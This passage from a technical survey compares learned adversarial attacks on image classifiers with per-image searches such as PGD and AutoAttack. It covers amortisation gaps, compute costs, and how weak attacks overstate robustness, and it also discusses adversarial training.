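Song and colleagues' own attack also searches through a trained decoder, but the code it searches over is a sentence. A language model proposes an edit, such as different weather or another background, an image editor carries it out, and the target model's scores guide the next proposal. The attack succeeded on 94.1% of images against ResNet-50 and 89.3% against Swin, using an average of 9 and 13 queries respectively. These figures cannot be compared with those in the table, because the edits can change every pixel by any amount. A model that fails on a heavily edited photograph may simply be bad at unusual scenes.

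Some of the sentences also worked on other images. Song and colleagues applied the sentences they had found against Swin to 21,500 new images of the same classes, and Swin misclassified 36.7% of the resulting images. It misclassified 27.5% when the sentences came from a simpler version of the attack that was not guided by earlier attempts. The gap overstates how much better the guided sentences are, because a class for which the attack had found no sentence counted as zero, and the simpler version succeeded less often.

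## What a learned attack saves and what it gives up

Whether a learned attack is worth training depends partly on its success rate and running time after training. It also depends on how much weaker its perturbations are than the best ones for the same images, and on how many images the attacker must process before the time saved makes up for the time spent on training.

### The amortisation gap

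Let ℓ(x, δ) be the attacker's loss for perturbation δ on image x, such as Carlini and Wagner's label term, which is low when the attack works. Let S be the set of permitted perturbations and g(x) the one that the learned attack produces. Then

amortisation gap = E[ℓ(x, g(x))] − E[min over δ in S of ℓ(x, δ)]

with both averages taken over new images. If the loss is 1 for a failed attack and 0 for a successful one, the gap is a difference in success rates.

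The gap can't be negative, because g(x) is a permitted perturbation. But nobody can compute the second term exactly for a large network, so researchers use the result of a strong per-image attack instead. If that attack misses the best perturbation, the measured gap is too small and may fall below zero.

The term "amortized" comes from variational inference, a way of fitting probability models in which a network predicts the solution to a small optimisation problem for each data point. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example on MNIST in which the network took 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

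Attackers can't expect savings on that scale. PGD with 20 steps takes 40 passes through the classifier, and FGSM takes two. An attack network the size of the classifier takes one pass, so it can be at most 40 times as fast as PGD and only twice as fast as FGSM.

According to Amos, one-pass prediction works best when the problems are similar, the solutions are unique and have at most a few thousand dimensions, and the user can accept approximate answers. Adversarial perturbations meet only some of these conditions. A perturbation for Inception v3 has 268,203 dimensions, and many different perturbations work on the same image. The lack of a unique solution matters less for generators such as AE4DNN, which don't have to match a known perturbation.

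### Three sources of the gap

Let ĝ be the trained network and g° the network of the same architecture with the lowest possible training loss. L is the average loss on new images and L̂ the average on the training images, and L\* and L̂\* are the same averages for the best perturbations. The gap L(ĝ) − L\* is then the sum of three parts:

- limits of the model: L̂(g°) − L̂\*
- imperfect training: L̂(ĝ) − L̂(g°)
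- failure to generalise: [L(ĝ) − L\*] − [L̂(ĝ) − L̂\*]

Failure to generalise is the easiest of the three parts to measure. Researchers can run the same per-image attack on training images and new images, and compare how far the learned attack falls short of it on each set. AE4DNN succeeded slightly more often on new images than on its training images, so its failures must come mostly from the other two parts.

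Training the same architecture for longer and from several random starts can reveal imperfect training. If any of these runs reaches a lower training loss, the first run did not reach the best possible loss, which remains unknown.

Researchers can test the limits of the model by enlarging the network until the training loss stops falling. Larger networks are often easier to train as well, so this test doesn't isolate the model's limits. Training the network on one image at a time tests only whether it can produce a good perturbation at all. When He and colleagues did this with their sparse attack, failures fell by about two thirds, so most of the failures came from using one set of weights for many images.

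*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) makes a similar distinction for variational inference. The approximation gap is the loss that remains with the best settings for each data point, and the amortisation gap is the extra loss from having a network predict those settings. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) found that the two were about equal on MNIST, but that the amortisation gap was much larger on CIFAR. A larger encoder mainly reduced the amortisation gap. But *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that a network that is too flexible generalises worse, so enlarging it can reduce one part of the gap and increase another.

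### A direct measurement on CIFAR-10

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, come close to measuring the gap for an attack. They look for a whole distribution of perturbations around each image:

δ = ε · tanh(u), where u is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ

One version of the attack optimises μ and σ separately for each image, with 20 steps and 10 random samples per step. The other trains a generator to predict them. Both use the same family of distributions, so the difference between their results estimates the amortisation gap. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers under attack at ε = 8/255, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

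| Classifier | PGD, 20 steps | Distribution optimised for each image | Distribution from a generator | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.24% | 9.24 |
| Trained on PGD examples | 50.03% | 49.97% | 50.46% | 0.49 |
| Trained on per-image distributions | 52.18% | 51.96% | 52.71% | 0.75 |
| Trained on a generator's distributions | 51.95% | 51.62% | 52.85% | 1.23 |

The gap is much smaller for the three adversarially trained classifiers, probably because their loss changes more smoothly around each image, which makes the gradient at the original image a good guide to the best perturbation. The generator receives that gradient as an input, along with a second one computed at an FGSM example. Dong and colleagues added both gradients because earlier work had got poor results from images alone.

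The generator's gradient inputs reduce the saving. Judging by the layer sizes, one pass through the generator takes about 2.6 times as many multiplications as one pass through the classifier. If forward and backward passes take the same amount of computation, the two gradients add another four classifier passes. The total is equivalent to nearly 7 classifier passes, compared with 40 for PGD. The attacker also needs the target model's weights for every new image, whereas Baluja and Fischer's networks don't need them once trained.

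### How many images pay for the training

Let C be the one-time cost of a learned attack, t₁ the time per image for the method it replaces, and t₂ its own time per image. It saves time overall once the number of images exceeds

N = C / (t₁ − t₂)

The marking network trained by Nguyen and colleagues saves 0.218 seconds per FGSM example on CIFAR-10. They don't report how long labelling and training took. If it took an hour, it would take about 16,500 examples (3,600 / 0.218) to recover that time. For FGSM on MNIST, where the network saves only 0.066 seconds per example, it would take about 54,500.

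This network handles only pictures of trucks that an attack has made the target model classify as horses. CIFAR-10 has just 6,000 pictures of trucks, so building the network would take more work than it saved unless the attacker made several adversarial examples from each one. A new target model would require new labels and a new network.

An hour may also be too low. Labelling tests one feature at a time, so 6,000 CIFAR-10 examples can take 6,000 × 3,072 = 18.4 million forward passes. The published timings don't include labelling, but the greedy algorithm's running time allows a rough estimate. The algorithm took 0.25 seconds per FGSM example and made between about 790 calls (if the first pass removed everything it could) and 4,896 (the worst case). At the same speed per call, labelling would take between 16 and 98 minutes.

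The 3,072 tests for one image could be faster in practice than the greedy algorithm, because they don't depend on each other and can run in large batches, while each step of the greedy algorithm depends on the previous result. Training then takes 300 passes over the 6,000 examples, or 1.8 million forward and backward passes through the autoencoder.

A generator can start saving time much sooner. L-BFGS needed about three minutes for 1,000 digits, so AE4DNN, which takes about a minute to set up, saves time after about 330 digits. But the formula assumes that both methods give equally good results, and AE4DNN failed on a third of new images. It might never save time compared with FGSM, which needs no training.

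The answer also depends on which resource the attacker wants to save. If queries are scarce and computation is plentiful, a decoder trained on a surrogate model, such as TREMBA's, can be worthwhile from the first image, because its training uses no queries to the target model.

### Starting from a learned guess

An attacker can refine the output of the network's single pass with a few search steps for the particular image, rather than run a full search. With PGD, the search starts from x + g(x) instead of a random point near x.

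A simpler option is to search only where the learned attack fails. Amos recommends this kind of fallback when a quick test can identify poor solutions. Here the test is one call to the classifier, which shows whether the attack worked. If the learned attack succeeds on a share p of images, the average time per image is t₂ + (1 − p) · t₁. In practice the saving may be smaller, because the remaining images are often the hardest to attack. The test doesn't show whether a successful perturbation is larger than necessary.

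The network can learn its guess with or without the later steps in mind. Amos reports that training through the steps helped in variational inference, because the network learned starting points from which the search did well. But this kind of training is expensive. If one step moves the guess y to y − α∇f(y), the derivative of the result with respect to y is

I − α∇²f(y)

which involves second derivatives of the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which stays constant under almost all tiny changes to y. The second term then disappears, so the network gets almost no information about how its guess affects the direction of the next step.

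*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) gives some evidence on how many steps a learned attacker needs. It trained attackers together with the classifiers they attacked. A one-step attacker that received the classifier's gradient reduced accuracy to 49.68%, compared with 47.72% under a 100-step gradient attack. A two-step attacker was about as strong as the 100-step attack. This suggests that using the gradient a second time can close most of the gap, although each attacker was paired with a different classifier.

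### Learned starting points for PGD

A good starting point can strengthen an attack even when no neural network chooses it. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) introduced output-diversified initialisation (ODI), which picks a random weight for each of the classifier's outputs and moves the image to change the weighted sum as much as possible. The search then starts from images with more varied outputs. Replacing two of PGD's steps with ODI steps made the attack stronger on every model tested.

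Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, learn from earlier successes which weights to use. Their attack, A³, works as follows:

1. Attack every image once from an ODI starting point with random weights.
2. Collect the weights from the successful attacks and add them up, output by output.
3. On later restarts, choose the weights for the correct label and one other random label so that they tend to have the same signs as these sums. Draw the remaining weights at random.
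4. Before each restart, drop the images that look hardest to fool, and spend the remaining steps on the others.

The only training data are the results of the first round, which the attack needs anyway, so training adds almost no initial work for later savings to offset.

With 150 steps per image, the attack was stronger with learned weights than with random ones on all 11 defended models tested. The learned weights lowered accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points more than random weights on seven models, and by 0.39 to 2.51 points more on the other four. Reversing the learned signs made the attack weaker than it was with random weights on every model, so the signs contain useful information.

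Most of the benefit of a better starting point required no learning. Against the Feature Scatter defence, with 500 steps per image, accuracy was 52.98% under ordinary PGD and 38.56% with random ODI weights. Learned weights lowered it to 37.92%, and dropping hard images lowered it to 36.75%. Comparing learned weights only with ordinary PGD would have made the gain from learning look like 15 points instead of 0.6.

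### What a fair comparison holds equal

Two attacks being compared should have the same distortion limit, measured the same way, and the same access to the target model. A generator that takes gradients as input should be compared with PGD, while one trained only on a surrogate should be compared with other transfer attacks. Both attacks should be run on the same images, with failures counted the same way.

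Measurements of computation should include everything the attacker has to do, which for a learned attack means making and labelling training examples, training the network and trying out settings. Training NAT's 512 initial generators alone took 128 hours. Timings should come from the same hardware and batch size and be reported with counts of forward and backward passes.

A strong baseline also needs random restarts, because an attack that has stopped improving from one starting point may still succeed from another. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered a defended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who added 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9%, though on a subset of 1,000 images.

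AutoAttack is the usual strong baseline. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) explains that it combines two improved versions of PGD with the boundary attack FAB and Square Attack, and notes that running it often takes longer than training the model.

AutoAttack is therefore easy to beat on speed. On one large CIFAR-10 model, it used about 5,120 forward and 1,290 backward passes per image, while A³ used about 450 forward and 220 backward and lowered the model's accuracy slightly more. Across nearly 50 models, A³ needed on average 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. The saving in forward passes is larger partly because A³ omits Square Attack, which uses thousands of forward passes and no backward ones.

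*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports that one run of its attack, GAMA-PGD, was about as strong as AutoAttack on a 100-class version of ImageNet. A learned attack that is much faster than AutoAttack may therefore save far less time over GAMA-PGD or A³.

### Making the iterations cheaper

Recent work has also reduced the computation needed for each step. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) observe that PGD repeats many of its computations. As the image changes less between steps, so do the values inside the network. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the input to one late layer changed by 47% at the start of the attack but by only 12% three steps later. The input to the first layer changed by only about 1% even at the start.

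Their attack, Spiking-PGD, checks every layer at every step. If a is the layer's input, it reuses the layer's previous output when

‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ / ‖aₜ‖ < ρ

and recomputes it otherwise. A higher threshold ρ skips more work but makes the attack less precise. Reuse also breaks the gradient, because a stored output doesn't depend on the current input. Hou and colleagues therefore take the gradient at the stored output and pass it back through the layer's weights as if the layer had just computed it. Without this correction, the attack was much weaker at low budgets.

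In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, Spiking-PGD reduced model accuracy more than PGD, iterated FGSM and iterated FGSM with momentum at every computational budget. Its advantage was largest at the smallest budgets. The other attacks saved computation by taking fewer steps.

Spiking-PGD's budget is a share of the operations in a 20-step attack, and the share of running time it saves may be smaller. This is because graphics processors handle large regular batches well, and the attack also has to store and compare the values at every layer. Spiking-PGD needs no training, unlike the gradient predictor for FGSM described earlier, but Hou and colleagues didn't compare it with a learned attack.

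When searches get faster, a learned attack must be used on more images to make up for its training time. If the search time per image falls to 30% of what it was, the learned attack needs at least 3.3 times as many images.

### Why weak attacks make a model look robust

A model's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. An attack tries only some of these perturbations, so the accuracy measured under it is an upper limit on robust accuracy. If a learned attack has an amortisation gap of 9 points in success rate, testing a model with that attack alone will overstate the model's robust accuracy by 9 points.

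The error can be far larger when a defence makes gradients unhelpful without removing the adversarial examples. The table gives the accuracy of six defended CIFAR-10 models from tests by Liu, Cheng and colleagues. The second column shows the accuracy reported by each defence's designers. PGD had 100 steps per image, split over four restarts.

| Defence | Reported | PGD | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
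| TRADES | 56.43% | 54.02% | 53.08% | 53.01% |
| MART | 65.04% | 58.09% | 56.29% | 56.20% |
| CNL | 79.67% | 40.26% | 40.22% | 39.83% |
| Feature Scatter | 60.60% | 54.63% | 36.62% | 36.31% |
| Interpolation | 68.70% | 66.72% | 36.45% | 36.21% |
| Regularization | 77.68% | 52.77% | 1.35% | 0.89% |

PGD left only 0.5 to 3 percentage points more accuracy than AutoAttack on most of the tested models, but 18 to 51 points more on the last three in the table. A tester who knows only the PGD result can't tell which group a model belongs to.

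Researchers have tested learned attacks less thoroughly. The classifier trained on PGD examples kept 50.46% accuracy against Dong and colleagues' generator, almost the same as against 20-step PGD. Its accuracy was 48.26% when an image counted as robust only if the classifier labeled it correctly under every attack in their main test suite. The generator alone therefore overstated robustness by at least 2.2 percentage points, and PGD alone by at least 1.8.

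Dong and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, which might have widened both differences. They retrained the generator for each defended model. A generator trained on an undefended classifier would probably do much worse, and we would learn little about the defence from its failure.

### Training classifiers on learned attacks

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by training it on adversarial examples. At each step, an attack looks for perturbations that raise the classifier's loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower it:

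minimise over θ: E[max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

where θ stands for the classifier's weights. Hou and colleagues estimate that the standard version, with ten PGD steps, costs about ten times as much as ordinary training. This looks like an ideal use for a learned attack, because the same images come up again and again. But the classifier changes after every update, so the attacker has to keep learning too, and there is no fixed training cost to spread over later images.

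Yu and colleagues proposed ASP, the attack that stores a pattern for each pair of classes, as a fast way to generate training examples. They made adversarial MNIST digits with three attacks and retrained their classifier.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.38% | 96.5% |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.79% | 52.3% |
| ASP | 1.71% | 45.94% |

After retraining, ASP still fooled the classifier on more than half the digits. According to the abstract, ASP reduced attack success by as much as 90%, but the table shows a reduction of that size only for FGSM. Yu and colleagues don't make clear whether they trained one classifier on all three attacks or a separate one on each. Either way, they didn't test an attack left out of training.

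Such a test is essential because a classifier can learn to resist one predictable attack and still fail against another. Dong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on FGSM examples, and it reached 79.86% accuracy under FGSM but 0.12% under 20-step PGD. A learned attack with little variety could cause the same problem.

Vigouroux and Picard (2018) ran into a related problem in *FUNN*. They trained one autoencoder to disturb MNIST digits and another to restore them, then built a classifier on the second one's encoder. An L-infinity version of DeepFool fooled this classifier on 4.13% of digits with 50 steps, but on 89.20% with 200. They couldn't train against larger perturbations because the attacking autoencoder then learned to turn the digits black.

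A learned attacker seems to be more useful for training when it has access to gradients. In *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, a classifier trained against an attacker that saw only the images remained vulnerable to an ordinary gradient attack. Training against attackers that received gradients worked better, and the two-step version produced a more robust classifier than training on ten-step gradient attacks did.

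Dong and colleagues also used their distributions to train CIFAR-10 classifiers. The next table gives the classifiers' accuracy. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if it was classified correctly under every attack in their main test suite.

| Training examples | Clean images | PGD, 100 steps | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.80% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| PGD | 86.91% | 49.40% | 48.26% |
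| Distribution optimised for each image | 86.89% | 51.69% | 50.56% |
| Distribution from a generator | 87.82% | 51.26% | 50.04% |

Training with the generator produced a more robust classifier than PGD training did, and the version optimised for each image produced a more robust one still. The improvement over PGD therefore seems to come from training on varied perturbations. The generator made training faster but lost about half a point of that improvement. The advantage over PGD shrank when Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with better training settings, including early stopping. The classifier trained with the generator then reached 54.58% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 54.20% for the one trained with PGD.

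An attack can also save computation by doing less work in each iteration. Hou and colleagues used Spiking-PGD for adversarial training, starting with a high threshold and lowering it as training went on. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50, while the attack was still skipping much of the computation, but recovered as the attack became more precise. The best classifier nearly matched ordinary PGD training on clean and adversarial images, with less than 30% of the computation and no second network to train.
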